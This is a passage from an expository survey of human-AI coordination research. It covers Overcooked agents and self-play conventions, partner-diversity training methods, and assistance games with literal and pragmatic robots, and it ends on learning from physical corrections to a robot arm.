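The planning agents were fast enough for only two kitchens. The joint planner's score dropped sharply with the simulated human, largely because it planned for a partner that moved as efficiently as possible and the simulated human was much slower. A planner given an exact model of the simulated human's behavior did better.

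The planner that used the other imitation did worse than the joint planner, which had no human model, even though both imitations came from recordings of the same game. To keep the computation manageable, Carroll and colleagues had made every agent deterministic, so each agent always did the same thing in the same situation. If the planner waited for its partner to step aside and the partner stood still, nothing changed, so the planner made the same wrong prediction at the next step and waited again. The agents often got caught in loops like this for the rest of the game.

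The learner used the same imitation model without this problem. Its training partner sampled actions from the model's probabilities, so the learner had practised with a partner that sometimes took unlikely actions. The failure therefore mainly shows the risk of planning on a single confident prediction. A planner that detected when its predictions were failing, as BIBeR and Tian's monitor do in traffic, might have escaped the loop.

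### How self-play creates private conventions

Suppose two copies of a cook each choose a direction round a ring, and both score 1 if they match and 0 if they collide. If the copies start by going clockwise 51% of the time, going clockwise scores 0.51 on average and going anticlockwise scores 0.49. Training then makes clockwise more common, which raises its average score further, until both copies always go that way. Another training run that started at 49% would settle on anticlockwise. Both runs produce cooks that score perfectly with their own copies, but a cook from one run always collides with a cook from the other.

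Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, explain why competitive self-play is less prone to this. Competing copies of an agent keep earning rewards for finding each other's weaknesses, so training keeps producing new situations. When the copies cooperate instead, they stop exploring once they reach an equilibrium, because neither gains by leaving it.

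The resulting conventions can be very obscure. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned the cooperative card game Hanabi and used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. In Asymmetric Advantages, their own self-play agent used only the top pot and waited there for a soup while its human partner filled the other pot. The self-play cars that gave way on the wrong road in Tartu also had a private convention.

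### Clashing conventions and unfamiliar situations

A self-play cook can also fail with a new partner because it ends up in a situation it has never seen. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis et al., 2025) separates this problem from clashing conventions with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which turns on a numbered light. Whichever button she presses, the animal determines whether the number is even or odd, so Bob can always work out which animal she saw. Yet self-play agents failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only about the lights used by the Alice he trained with.

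To test the same idea in the kitchens, Gessler and colleagues trained ten self-play agents in the usual way and ten more with varied starting positions. From time to time they paired up the agents in the second group, saved situations from those games, and started later training games from them. Each agent still trained only with its own copy. These are the average scores:

| Kitchen | Usual training, with own copy | Usual training, with another agent | Varied starts, with own copy | Varied starts, with another agent |
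|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar situations cause most of the failures in these kitchens. That fits the results in Forced Coordination, where the gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners shrank from 61 points to 8. In Coordination Ring, the score with other agents doubled, but the gap shrank only from 118 points to 71. The cooks there have to agree on a direction, so clashing conventions may explain much of the remaining gap.

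These scores don't show how the agents would do with people. In Cramped Room, independently trained agents worked together almost perfectly, probably because they had all found the same strategy. But when Gessler and colleagues played alongside Carroll's published agents in that kitchen, the agents could stop making progress if the person left plates on several counters. Some stood in a corner, while others kept picking up the same onion and putting it down.

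The results also support another explanation of the 2019 findings, that the imitation helped only because its erratic behaviour exposed the learner to more situations, whether or not it resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues considered this unlikely, partly because population training should have had a similar benefit and didn't. But their population had only three agents, so it may have offered little variety.

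### Training with varied partners and no human data

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tried a much larger population in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 self-play agents from different random starting points. It saves a copy of each agent at the start of training, at half its final score, and at the end. A new agent then learns to work with all 96 copies, which stay fixed. The copies vary in their conventions because the agents started from different points, and in skill because they were saved at different stages.

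In a study with 114 participants, people served significantly more soups with this agent than with agents trained by self-play, by population training, or by Strouse and colleagues' version of the 2019 method. They also preferred it as a partner, though the preference over the 2019 method was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). Including unskilled partners in training more than doubled the number of soups served per game with a simulated human, from 4.7 to 10.6. People often stand still while they think, which a fully trained self-play agent rarely does, so practice with unskilled partners may have prepared the agent for these pauses.

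The study also replicated part of the 2019 result, finding again that training with an imitation of people worked better than self-play. The comparison with Fictitious Co-Play is less reliable because Strouse and colleagues trained their imitation on only five human recordings per kitchen, while Carroll and colleagues had about 16.

### Varied partners based on human data

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found the opposite ranking in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*. They tested with 80 people in Counter Circuit and in a harder kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter, where the cooks can make onion or tomato soup and the wrong ingredient can spoil the dish.

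Their own method, GAMMA, trains a neural network on recordings of cooks working together. The network compresses each cook's way of playing into a short list of numbers, and can turn any such list back into a playable partner. A list halfway between two known cooks gives a new cook with a mixture of their habits. The robot trains with a freshly generated partner in every game. These are some of the average scores with people:

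| Robot's training partners | Human data | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play population | No | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Imitation of people (2019 method) | Yes | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Population rewarded for variety | No | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| GAMMA, based on that population | No | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| GAMMA, adjusted towards people | Yes | 91.1 | 93.1 |

The 2019 method scored more than twice as much as Fictitious Co-Play in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues used only eight self-play agents, compared with Strouse and colleagues' 32, but this probably explains little of the reversal. When Strouse and colleagues reduced the number from 32 to eight in tests with a simulated human, the score fell only from 10.6 to 9.1. The studies also differed in their learning algorithms and in what the agents could see, so neither ranking establishes a general fact about human data.

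The method in the last row starts with simulated partners and makes them behave more like humans. Liang and colleagues retrained part of the network on the human recordings, then generated partners close to the average human style. This method scored highest in both kitchens. In the harder kitchen, though, its lead over the 2019 method wasn't significant (p = 0.43), and its lead over the version without human data was small compared with the uncertainty.

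Training on small amounts of human data can also harm performance. In an earlier test in the harder kitchen, an agent scored 34 with people when its whole network was retrained on the recordings, and 104 when only the part that generates actions was retrained. Liang and colleagues found in simulation that a stronger penalty on the network's compressed descriptions of play largely fixed the problem.

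Another way to use human data is to add imitation to self-play, so that training settles on the convention a group already uses. Carroll and colleagues describe a method by Lerer and Peysakhovich that does this, and Cornelisse and colleagues later did the same for driving. Lerer and Peysakhovich's method assumes that the group has reached an equilibrium and that the robot only needs to play its part. GAMMA instead keeps the simulated partners close to people without constraining the robot's own behavior. That may suit a kitchen better, because the best way to help a slow or erratic cook may not be what another person would do.

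### Searching for partners the robot handles badly

GAMMA generates its partners at random, so the robot may spend much of its training with partners it already handles well. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, added a second learner that looks for difficult ones. Simply looking for partners with whom the robot scores badly would favour useless partners, such as one that stands in a corner. Their method, GOAT, therefore looks for partners with high regret:

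regret = partner's score with its own copy − partner's score with the robot

Suppose one partner scores 100 with its copy and 40 with the robot. The regret is the difference, 60, so the robot has something to learn from this partner. A partner that never moves scores 0 with its copy and perhaps 20 with the robot, because the robot cooks alone. The regret is −20, so the search doesn't select this partner. The search can choose among the partners that the network generates but can't change the network, which prevents it from producing partners that sabotage the game.

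With 40 participants, GOAT scored 38% higher than the previous best method in Multi-strategy Counter. The two methods didn't differ significantly in Counter Circuit, where Chaudhary and colleagues think both are close to the best possible score. The previous best method in this study was the version of GAMMA without human data, so the results don't show whether GOAT also beats the version adjusted towards people.

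### Training in many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues had trained a separate agent for each kitchen. They suggested that self-play might work better if one agent had to learn many kitchens, because the agent would need more general ways of coordinating. Jha and colleagues tested this six years later with a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ kitchens. Their agent trained only with a copy of itself, in a kitchen that kept changing, and never trained in the original five.

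Eighty people then played in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The agent scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play, although Fictitious Co-Play had trained in those kitchens. It scored lower than E3T, a self-play method that makes one partner act partly at random and trains the robot to predict its partner's actions. But people rated the new agent as more enjoyable and less frustrating to work with than E3T, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that the agent lost points by adapting to people with poor strategies.

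Agents trained in many kitchens can still develop private conventions. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained several agents this way and found that, in one situation in Coordination Ring, some preferred to go clockwise and others anticlockwise. They then trained a new agent in many kitchens, partnering it with versions of all these agents from early, middle and late in their training.

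With 73 participants in the same two kitchens, this agent scored significantly higher than Jha and colleagues' method, Fictitious Co-Play and three other methods. Participants also rated it the most adaptable. These trials with people didn't include the 2019 method, E3T, GAMMA or GOAT, so there is still no single ranking of the best methods.

Zhang and colleagues' agent also learns to predict the next state of the kitchen from what it has seen and its own next action. To do this well, it has to anticipate its partner. It predicted people's movements better than chance, and its internal state carried information about its partner's skill. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, relying on the partner to add another. With a weaker partner, it went to the other pot, where its onion would complete a soup. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered the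 agent's scores when it was paired with other trained agents.

### Language models as cooks

Language models can draw on a great deal of text about how people cook and cooperate, but speed is a problem, as it was at the pedestrian crossing. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) turns a model's reasoning into a decision tree and measures both the score and the time each decision takes. It compares the tree with Fictitious Co-Play and with ProAgent, which uses a language model to infer a teammate's intentions, but not with GAMMA or GOAT. *DPMT* (2025) describes an agent designed to reason about a human partner in real time, but tests it in a different set of kitchens, so its results are hard to compare with those above.

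Some cooking tests for language models don't involve an unfamiliar partner. In *DuoCook* (2026), one model controls both cooks from images of the kitchen. This tests planning and the division of labour, but the model doesn't have to guess which convention a partner follows, so a high score is weak evidence of how well it would work with a person.

### Which conclusions from 2019 still hold

The argument about mistakes by opponents and partners follows from the structure of the games, so later results don't affect it. Self-play in a single kitchen also still prepares agents poorly for working with people, which Strouse and colleagues and Jha and colleagues both confirmed with new participants.

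The case for human data is weaker than it looked, because agents trained without any now work well with people, and some beat the 2019 method. Human recordings can still help, because a robot can't learn which conventions are common just by practising with varied partners. Suppose two strangers each name one side of a coin and win if they match. A robot that has practised equally with partners who say heads and partners who say tails can do no better than 50% on the first try. If 80% of people say heads, a robot that has learned this from recordings can win 80% of the time. In a kitchen, the robot can watch its partner for a few seconds and adjust, so the advantage of human data is probably smaller.

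The successful cooks learned to respond to many kinds of partner by practising with them, without using a hand-built strategic model or inferring what their partner wanted. This was feasible because the score was known, the simulator was fast and a mistake wasted only a few seconds. If only the person knew which dish to make, the cooks would no longer know the score.

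## Showing a robot what you want, with coloured tiles and toy blocks

When only one person knows what dinner will be, a robot helper has to work it out from what that person does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game.

### Why it pays to teach

An assistance game is a common-payoff game in which the person and the robot both receive the person's reward. That reward depends on a value θ, such as the recipe. The person knows θ from the start, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value, which it updates as it watches the person. The robot always aims to earn reward for the person, so if it learns that someone wants coffee, it makes coffee for them rather than trying to get some for itself.

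Neither player gets a bonus for teaching or learning, but both can lead to a higher reward. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so someone working alone would make two staples. A robot that expects this behaviour would conclude that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of both, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is better whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55, although someone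 working alone would choose it only at exactly 0.5.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if they were alone, but a robot that learns from their actions gives them a reason to act differently. A literal person acts only to achieve the goal, while a pedagogic person also acts to show the robot what the goal is. A literal robot assumes that people are literal, and a pragmatic robot assumes that they are pedagogic.

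*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a cooking example. A sandwich and a soup both need bread and meat, but only the soup needs tomatoes. A literal person who wants soup may start with any of the three, so the robot often can't tell what she is making. In the best joint solution, she starts with tomatoes if she wants soup and waits a turn if she wants a sandwich. The pragmatic robot infers from the pause that she wants a sandwich, because she would have added tomatoes if she wanted soup.

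In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) simulated a similar game with four recipes and a noisily rational person, whose choices are more random when the parameter β is lower. With β at 5, a pedagogic person and a pragmatic robot made the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal pair. With β at 1, the person was too noisy to teach the robot much, and the success rates were 29% and 24%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

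The simulated people behaved exactly as the robot's model predicted, but real Overcooked players often stood still to think, and a robot that treats every pause as a request for a sandwich would misread them. A person and a robot can also have several equally good codes to choose from. Fisac and colleagues describe a person who presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. It is natural to press the blue button for the blue object, but pressing it for the red one is also an equilibrium if both sides expect it. Teaching through actions therefore brings back the problem of equilibrium selection.

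### A walk across the grass

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when a robot is wrong about whether a person is teaching. In their example, a robot that already knows it may walk on the pavement watches someone walk to a goal and tries to learn whether it may also walk on the grass.

If the grass is off limits, everyone takes the pavement. If the grass is fine, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to make the point. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees someone take the pavement. For a literal robot, Bayes' theorem gives

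P(grass is fine | pavement) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = 1/3

A pragmatic robot puts the probability at 0, because a teacher would have used the grass if she could.

If the person was teaching, the pragmatic robot is right, and the literal robot leans the right way but too weakly. If she was literal and happened to take the pavement, the grass may well be fine. The literal robot still gives that a one-in-three chance, but the pragmatic robot wrongly gives it a probability of 0, which no later evidence can raise under Bayes' theorem.

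To put numbers on the two mistakes, take the robot's belief that the grass is fine, subtract the truth (1 or 0), and square the result. These are the average penalties when the grass is fine half the time:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedagogic person** | 0.06 | 0 |
| **Literal person** | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The penalty matters here because it depends on how confident the robot is. If only the robot's best guess counted, the two robots would do equally well, since both guess "off limits" after seeing the pavement and "fine" after seeing the grass.

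### Which mistake costs more

Milli and Dragan proved that the same ranking holds in every common-payoff game. Let U be the shared payoff, H0 and H1 the literal and pedagogic person, and R0 and R1 the literal and pragmatic robot. Then

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. R1 is the best response to H1, so no other robot does better with a pedagogic person.
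2. H1 does at least as well as H0 with a literal robot, because a pedagogic person changes her behaviour only in ways that help such a robot.
3. R0 is the best response to H0, so no other robot does better with a literal person.

The proof holds even if people are irrational in many ways, as long as teaching doesn't lead to worse results with a literal robot. But each robot has to respond optimally to its own type of person, which requires an accurate model of how that type behaves, including their mistakes.

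So a pragmatic robot with a literal person never does better than a literal robot with a pedagogic person. The literal robot also has the better worst case, since U(H0, R0) is at least U(H0, R1). But which robot is better on average depends on how many people teach. In the grass example, the pragmatic robot has the lower average penalty if more than 60% of people teach.

A simulation from the year before by Malik and colleagues fits most of the ranking. They paired robots and people in the cooking game with four recipes. The table shows how often the pairs made the right dish when the robot was right about how noisy the person was but could be wrong about whether she was teaching.

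| Simulated person | Pragmatic robot | Literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, always picks the best action | 100% | 100% |
| Pedagogic, noisy | 97% | 75% |
| Literal, always picks the best action | 74% | 70% |
| Literal, noisy | 41% | 48% |

The results with noisy people follow the ranking exactly. In the third row, the pragmatic robot appears to beat the literal robot's best response, which is impossible, so the difference is probably due to chance or approximate planning. With noisy people, the pragmatic robot gains 22 percentage points if the person teaches and loses 7 if she doesn't. It therefore does better on average if more than about a quarter of people teach, a much lower share than in the grass example.

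### Coloured tiles

Milli and Dragan then tested the robots on real demonstrations from *Showing versus Doing* by Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), which first appeared in 2016. Sixty people moved through a grid of coloured tiles to a goal, though the analysis excluded two of them because of missing data. Each tile colour (orange, purple or cyan) could either be safe or lose the player 2 points, which makes eight possible objectives. The participants knew which colours were safe.

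Half of them played only for points, worth two cents each. The other half also knew that another person would watch their route and then cross a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. People in this group wandered over several safe colours and often looped back, revisiting tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the first group. Both groups earned about the same number of points in their own grids. Ho and colleagues also found that a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that people are not teaching, learned the objectives better from the group that was teaching.

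In Milli and Dragan's test, each robot watched a demonstration and picked the most probable of the eight objectives. As the ranking predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with pedagogic people. But with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic one, though the difference wasn't significant. The ranking predicts the opposite, and the pragmatic robot did do better in simulations where people followed the pedagogic model exactly.

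One explanation is that some of the teachers weren't really teaching. The pedagogic model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still ahead, so the mixture can't be the whole explanation. People must also have departed from the pedagogic model in other ways, which hurt the pragmatic robot more because it relied on that model.

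A small pilot study by Malik and colleagues, however, favoured a pragmatic robot over a literal one. Twelve people cooked with both and knew which one expected them to teach. The robots did about equally well with two to four recipes, but the pragmatic robot did significantly better with five. Ten of the twelve preferred it. The participants were mostly technical, and each game lasted only two turns, which left little room for unusual teaching styles. Several said they had behaved much the same with both robots, and one described trying to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. If people often do this unprompted, a pragmatic robot is safer than its worst case suggests.

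### When a better prediction gives a worse inference

Milli and Dragan tried giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of people, one that mixes literal and pedagogic behaviour at every step. This model predicted the teachers' movements far better than either pure model, but the robot's guesses about the objective were no more accurate.

Their explanation is that predicting actions and inferring objectives are different tasks. In their example, recast here as a choice of routes, three people have objective A and six have objective B:

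| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with objective A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| People with objective B | 0 | 2 | 4 |

One model matches these proportions exactly. A second model matches them for A but reverses the figures for B, with two-thirds in the middle and one-third on the right. The first model makes the observed routes four times as probable as the second does.

Suppose a robot starts with even odds on A and B. Under either model, the left route means A and the right route means B, so only the middle route is ambiguous. The first model gives even odds there, and the second gives B a probability of two-thirds. Three people took the middle route, and two of them had objective B. The second model predicts people's routes less accurately, but it infers their objectives better, giving the true ones a combined probability of 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.148, compared with 1/2 × 1/2 ×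 1/2, or 0.125, under the first.

This example depends on a bad prior. B is twice as common as A, and a robot with the correct prior would also get two-thirds from the first model. As with the planner that merged in front of an aggressive driver, one error happens to cancel another. But the general point holds even with a correct prior, because a model can raise its prediction score by getting better at details unrelated to the objective, such as how often people double back regardless of what they want, while getting worse at the details that distinguish one objective from another.

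Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found conditions under which better models do help. They consider objectives described by continuous weights. Their main condition is roughly that making something more valuable never turns a person back towards an action they had started to avoid. The expected squared error in the weights is then at most

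(2/c) × the model's average prediction error

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. A nearly perfect model therefore guarantees nearly correct weights. But the formula only limits the error, so the better of two mediocre models can still give the worse inference. Without the condition, Hong and colleagues could construct cases in which a tiny modelling error, placed exactly where the robot had data, made the inferred weights almost as wrong as possible. They think such cases are unlikely in practice.

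*Human irrationality* (2021) compares robots that know how a simulated person is irrational with robots that always assume noisy rationality. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality hurt inference far more than the irrationality itself did. For instance, a short-sighted person may head for a poor reward because she can't see a better one further away, and a robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that she likes the poor one. A robot that mistakes a literal person for a teacher makes the same kind of error.

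### The cost of solving an assistance game

Assistance games are also hard to solve. The person's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, which depends on what she would have done with every other goal. A planner that solves for both players therefore has to consider rules that assign an action to each possible goal. With three actions and six recipes as the possible goals, there are 3⁶, or 729, such rules at every step.

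Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid this. During planning, the robot's intended reply to each of the person's actions is already known, so the planner can calculate the person's best action for each goal separately and skip the other rules. With two ingredients and three recipes, this cut the time to find the best solution from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four or more recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one took less than half a second. The method also works with noisily rational people. But the robot still has to plan over everything it might come to believe, which remains intractable in general.

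Engineers can handle much larger problems if they solve only for the robot's behaviour. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistant for a Minecraft-like game in which a person builds one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. They used a fixed model of the person, based on a planning algorithm and recordings of five people. A neural network then learned to guess the house and the person's next action, and a search used these guesses to choose the assistant's moves. With the simulated person, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and cut the person's building actions from 245 to 179.

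Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when they built alone. If it built the walls too high and the person removed a block or two, it took down the rest of the extra blocks. People rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant that imitated human helpers. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't have to decide whether people are literal or pedagogic. Half of their recordings showed people working with a human assistant, so the data already included any teaching. But their simulated person doesn't change how she teaches as the assistant improves, so this approach leaves out part of the original game.

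Learning both sides together has a known limit. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a repeated game whose goal can change each round. With ten goals and five actions per player, the pair has about 30 billion joint strategies. In the long run, their efficient algorithms earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best strategy's reward. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of problems, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt. The 63% guarantee requires the person to follow a learning algorithm too, so we can infer little from it about untrained users.

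### The inference ceiling

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026), a reply to Milli and Dragan, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a literal robot has a serious fault of its own, because it can leave people unable to correct it. They also identify a class of games in which pragmatic reasoning takes little computation.

In the toy-block example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more, with the person going first. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

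A literal person who wants the wide shape always adds a side block. One who wants the tall shape is equally likely to start with either block. Let b be the robot's prior probability that she wants the wide shape. After seeing a side block, a literal robot's belief in the wide shape is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is the same calculation as for the grass. Setting b to 1/2 gives 2/3, the literal robot's belief that the grass is off limits after it sees someone take the pavement.

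The formula assumes that the person never makes a mistake. If she sometimes does, a side block is weaker evidence for the wide shape, so 2b/(1 + b) is the highest probability the robot can give that shape after one action. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. More generally, if k actions are equally good for the true goal, and all of them are among m actions that are equally good for the alternative, the ceiling is mb/(mb + k(1 − b)). It is below 1 unless the robot was already certain of the true goal.

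After a side block, the robot adds another side block only if its belief in the wide shape is above 1/2. That requires 2b/(1 + b) > 1/2, or b > 1/3. Suppose b is 0.2 and the person wants the wide shape. The robot will complete the tall shape wherever she puts her block. If she adds a side block, the robot's belief rises only to 1/3, so it puts its block on top. If she puts her block on top, the robot concludes that she wants the tall shape and adds a side block.

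The example is deliberately short. With more turns, each ambiguous side block would double the odds on the wide shape. If the person could also remove blocks, they could correct the robot directly. The ceiling is a problem mainly when the robot acts on little evidence and its actions are hard to undo.

### Four levels of reasoning

To get past the ceiling, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use a short version of level-k reasoning:

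1. H0, a literal person, acts as if she were alone.
2. R1, a literal robot, assumes that it is watching H0. It usually picks the best reply but sometimes makes mistakes.
3. H2, a pedagogic person, chooses the action that leads to the best result with R1.
4. R3, a pragmatic robot, assumes that it is watching H2.

Only the last robot is real, and it works through the other three when it plans. Milli and Dragan number the levels differently, so their R1 corresponds to R3 here.

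The method works because H2 allows for R1's mistakes. If R1 has a β of 1 and b is 0.2, their formulas give H2 these expected scores:

| Her goal | Side block | Top block |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone building the tall shape alone could start with either block. With R1, she does better to start with the top block, because that makes her goal unambiguous and R1 then makes fewer mistakes. Someone who wants the wide shape still starts with a side block. Each goal now has its own first block, so if the person reliably picks the better option, R3 can infer the wide shape with certainty from a side block.

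How reliable she has to be depends on the prior. With the same numbers, a side block raises R3's belief in the wide shape to 31% if her β is 1, 71% if it is 5 and 95% if it is 10. The literal robot's belief can reach 33% at most, so pragmatic reasoning doesn't help when a person's choices are very noisy. If b is 0.01, her β has to be about 270 before R3's belief passes one half, because the two options for the tall shape then differ by less than 0.02 points, which few people would notice.

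The imagined robot, R1, also has to make mistakes sometimes. If it never did and b were below 1/3, someone who wanted the wide shape would score 0 with either block and someone who wanted the tall one would score 2 with either, so neither would have a reason to signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that as R1 becomes more reliable, H2's reliability has to grow exponentially to keep the signal clear.

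### When one action is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible strategies for both players when the game meets two conditions:

- For each goal, H2 has at least one best action, and no action is best for two goals.
- Signalling costs nothing, so after any of these actions an informed robot could still achieve the best score for the goal.

The robot then learns the goal from one action and plans the rest of the task as if it had known the goal from the start. An algorithm can check the conditions and find the signals in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions, which is about as fast as planning with a known goal.

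The conditions are quite restrictive. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) had already pointed out that the 2017 form of pragmatic-pedagogic reasoning doesn't guarantee a distinct signal for every goal. The first condition requires at least as many actions as goals, which rules out Laidlaw and colleagues' game, with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses and some 20,000 actions. The office-supplies game fails the second condition, because the person with θ at 0.49 gives up 0.02 in reward to teach. In the tile experiment, participants gave up nothing on average by teaching, but a single move in one of four directions can't distinguish eight objectives. A whole route might, and participants did use whole routes to teach.

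In the block game, both conditions hold for any prior strictly between 0 and 1. The computed results match the theory. The literal robot's belief levels off at the ceiling however reliable the person is, while the pragmatic robot's approaches certainty. No human participants were involved, and the results don't cover the case Milli and Dragan were worried about, in which a pragmatic robot is paired with a literal person.

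### The block game with a literal person

The missing case is easy to work out. Suppose 20% of people want the wide shape, the robot's prior matches this, and nobody makes mistakes. A literal person who wants the tall shape starts with a side block half the time. The pragmatic robot then feels certain that she wants the wide shape, adds another side block and spoils the tall one. These are the average scores out of 2:

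| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedagogic person** | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| **Literal person** | 1.6 | 1.2 |

This is the same ranking as Milli and Dragan's, so the reply doesn't overturn it, even with an example chosen to show the benefits of pragmatic reasoning. The pragmatic robot does better on average only if more than half of people teach. If just 1% of people wanted the wide shape, 98% would have to teach for the pragmatic robot to do better.

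Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control, whether or not its model of them is accurate. The argument is stronger when the prior is wrong. Suppose the robots still believe that 20% of people want the wide shape, but half of them do. The literal robot builds the tall shape for everyone and averages 1.0. The pragmatic robot averages 1.5 even if every person is literal, because it changes its plan when it sees a side block. With literal people, the pragmatic robot does better whenever the prior is below 1/3 but more than 1/3 of people want the wide shape. If the prior is above 1/3, the literal robot also responds to a side block by placing another, so the two robots do equally well.

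The choice therefore depends partly on which assumption is more likely to be wrong. An engineer who has good data on what people want, but little idea of whether they are trying to teach the robot, has reason to prefer the literal robot. If the prior over what people want is a guess, the pragmatic robot may be safer.

The two robots also differ in what people can do about a mistake. Someone who wants the tall shape can always get it from the pragmatic robot by starting with the top block, and she might discover this after one failure. With the literal robot and a low prior, someone who wants the wide shape has no such move. Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler robots may be better if people find them easier to teach, but in the block game some people can't teach the simpler, literal robot at all.

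## Sharing control of a wrist exoskeleton

In the block game, people could show the robot what they wanted only by choosing where to put a block. Someone in contact with a robot can also push it. A push is evidence of what the person wants, and it also helps move the robot. Engineers have built controllers around both ideas.

### A push as a correction

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee to a table, and the person next to it pushes the arm down because she wants the cup carried lower. Most robots that work in contact with people use impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a spring centred on its planned path. The arm gives way while she pushes but returns to the same path when she lets go, so she has to push again.

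Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treat the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective. Their robot's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the length of the path and the cup's closeness to the table, and only the person knows the right weights. The robot learns them during the task:

1. It plans the best path for its current weights and follows it with impedance control.
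2. When the person pushes, it bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push. It takes the result to be the path she would prefer.
3. It totals each feature along both paths and updates the weights: new weights = old weights + α × (totals for her path − totals for its own path).
4. It plans again with the new weights.

If her push raises the total for closeness to the table from 0.3 to 0.5, and the learning rate α is 2, the weight on closeness rises by 0.4. The robot then keeps the cup low for the rest of the task, and it would do the same over a second table.

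People also make accidental changes when they correct a robot. Someone pulling the arm down may also pull it towards herself, and the robot would conclude that she wants the cup near her. Losey and colleagues therefore tried updating only the weight of the feature that changed most. A simulated person who made such accidental changes had to correct this robot during 3.56 time steps on average, compared with 5.24 for a robot that updated every weight.

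Ten people then taught a real arm to keep a cup upright, carry it lower and avoid a laptop. They spent significantly less effort and time pushing the learning robot than one with ordinary impedance control. The researchers had chosen the right paths and demonstrated them beforehand, so nearly every push in this study was a correction. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) later removed the need for a list of features by training a neural network to score a person's movements higher than slightly altered versions of them.

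Losey and colleagues note that the most general version of their problem is an assistance game. To get an answer in real time, their robot plans as if it were alone and learns from a push only after it happens. It never relies on the person to move the arm. That makes sense for carrying a cup of coffee, but in some tasks the person is supposed to do part of the work.

### A push as a share of the work

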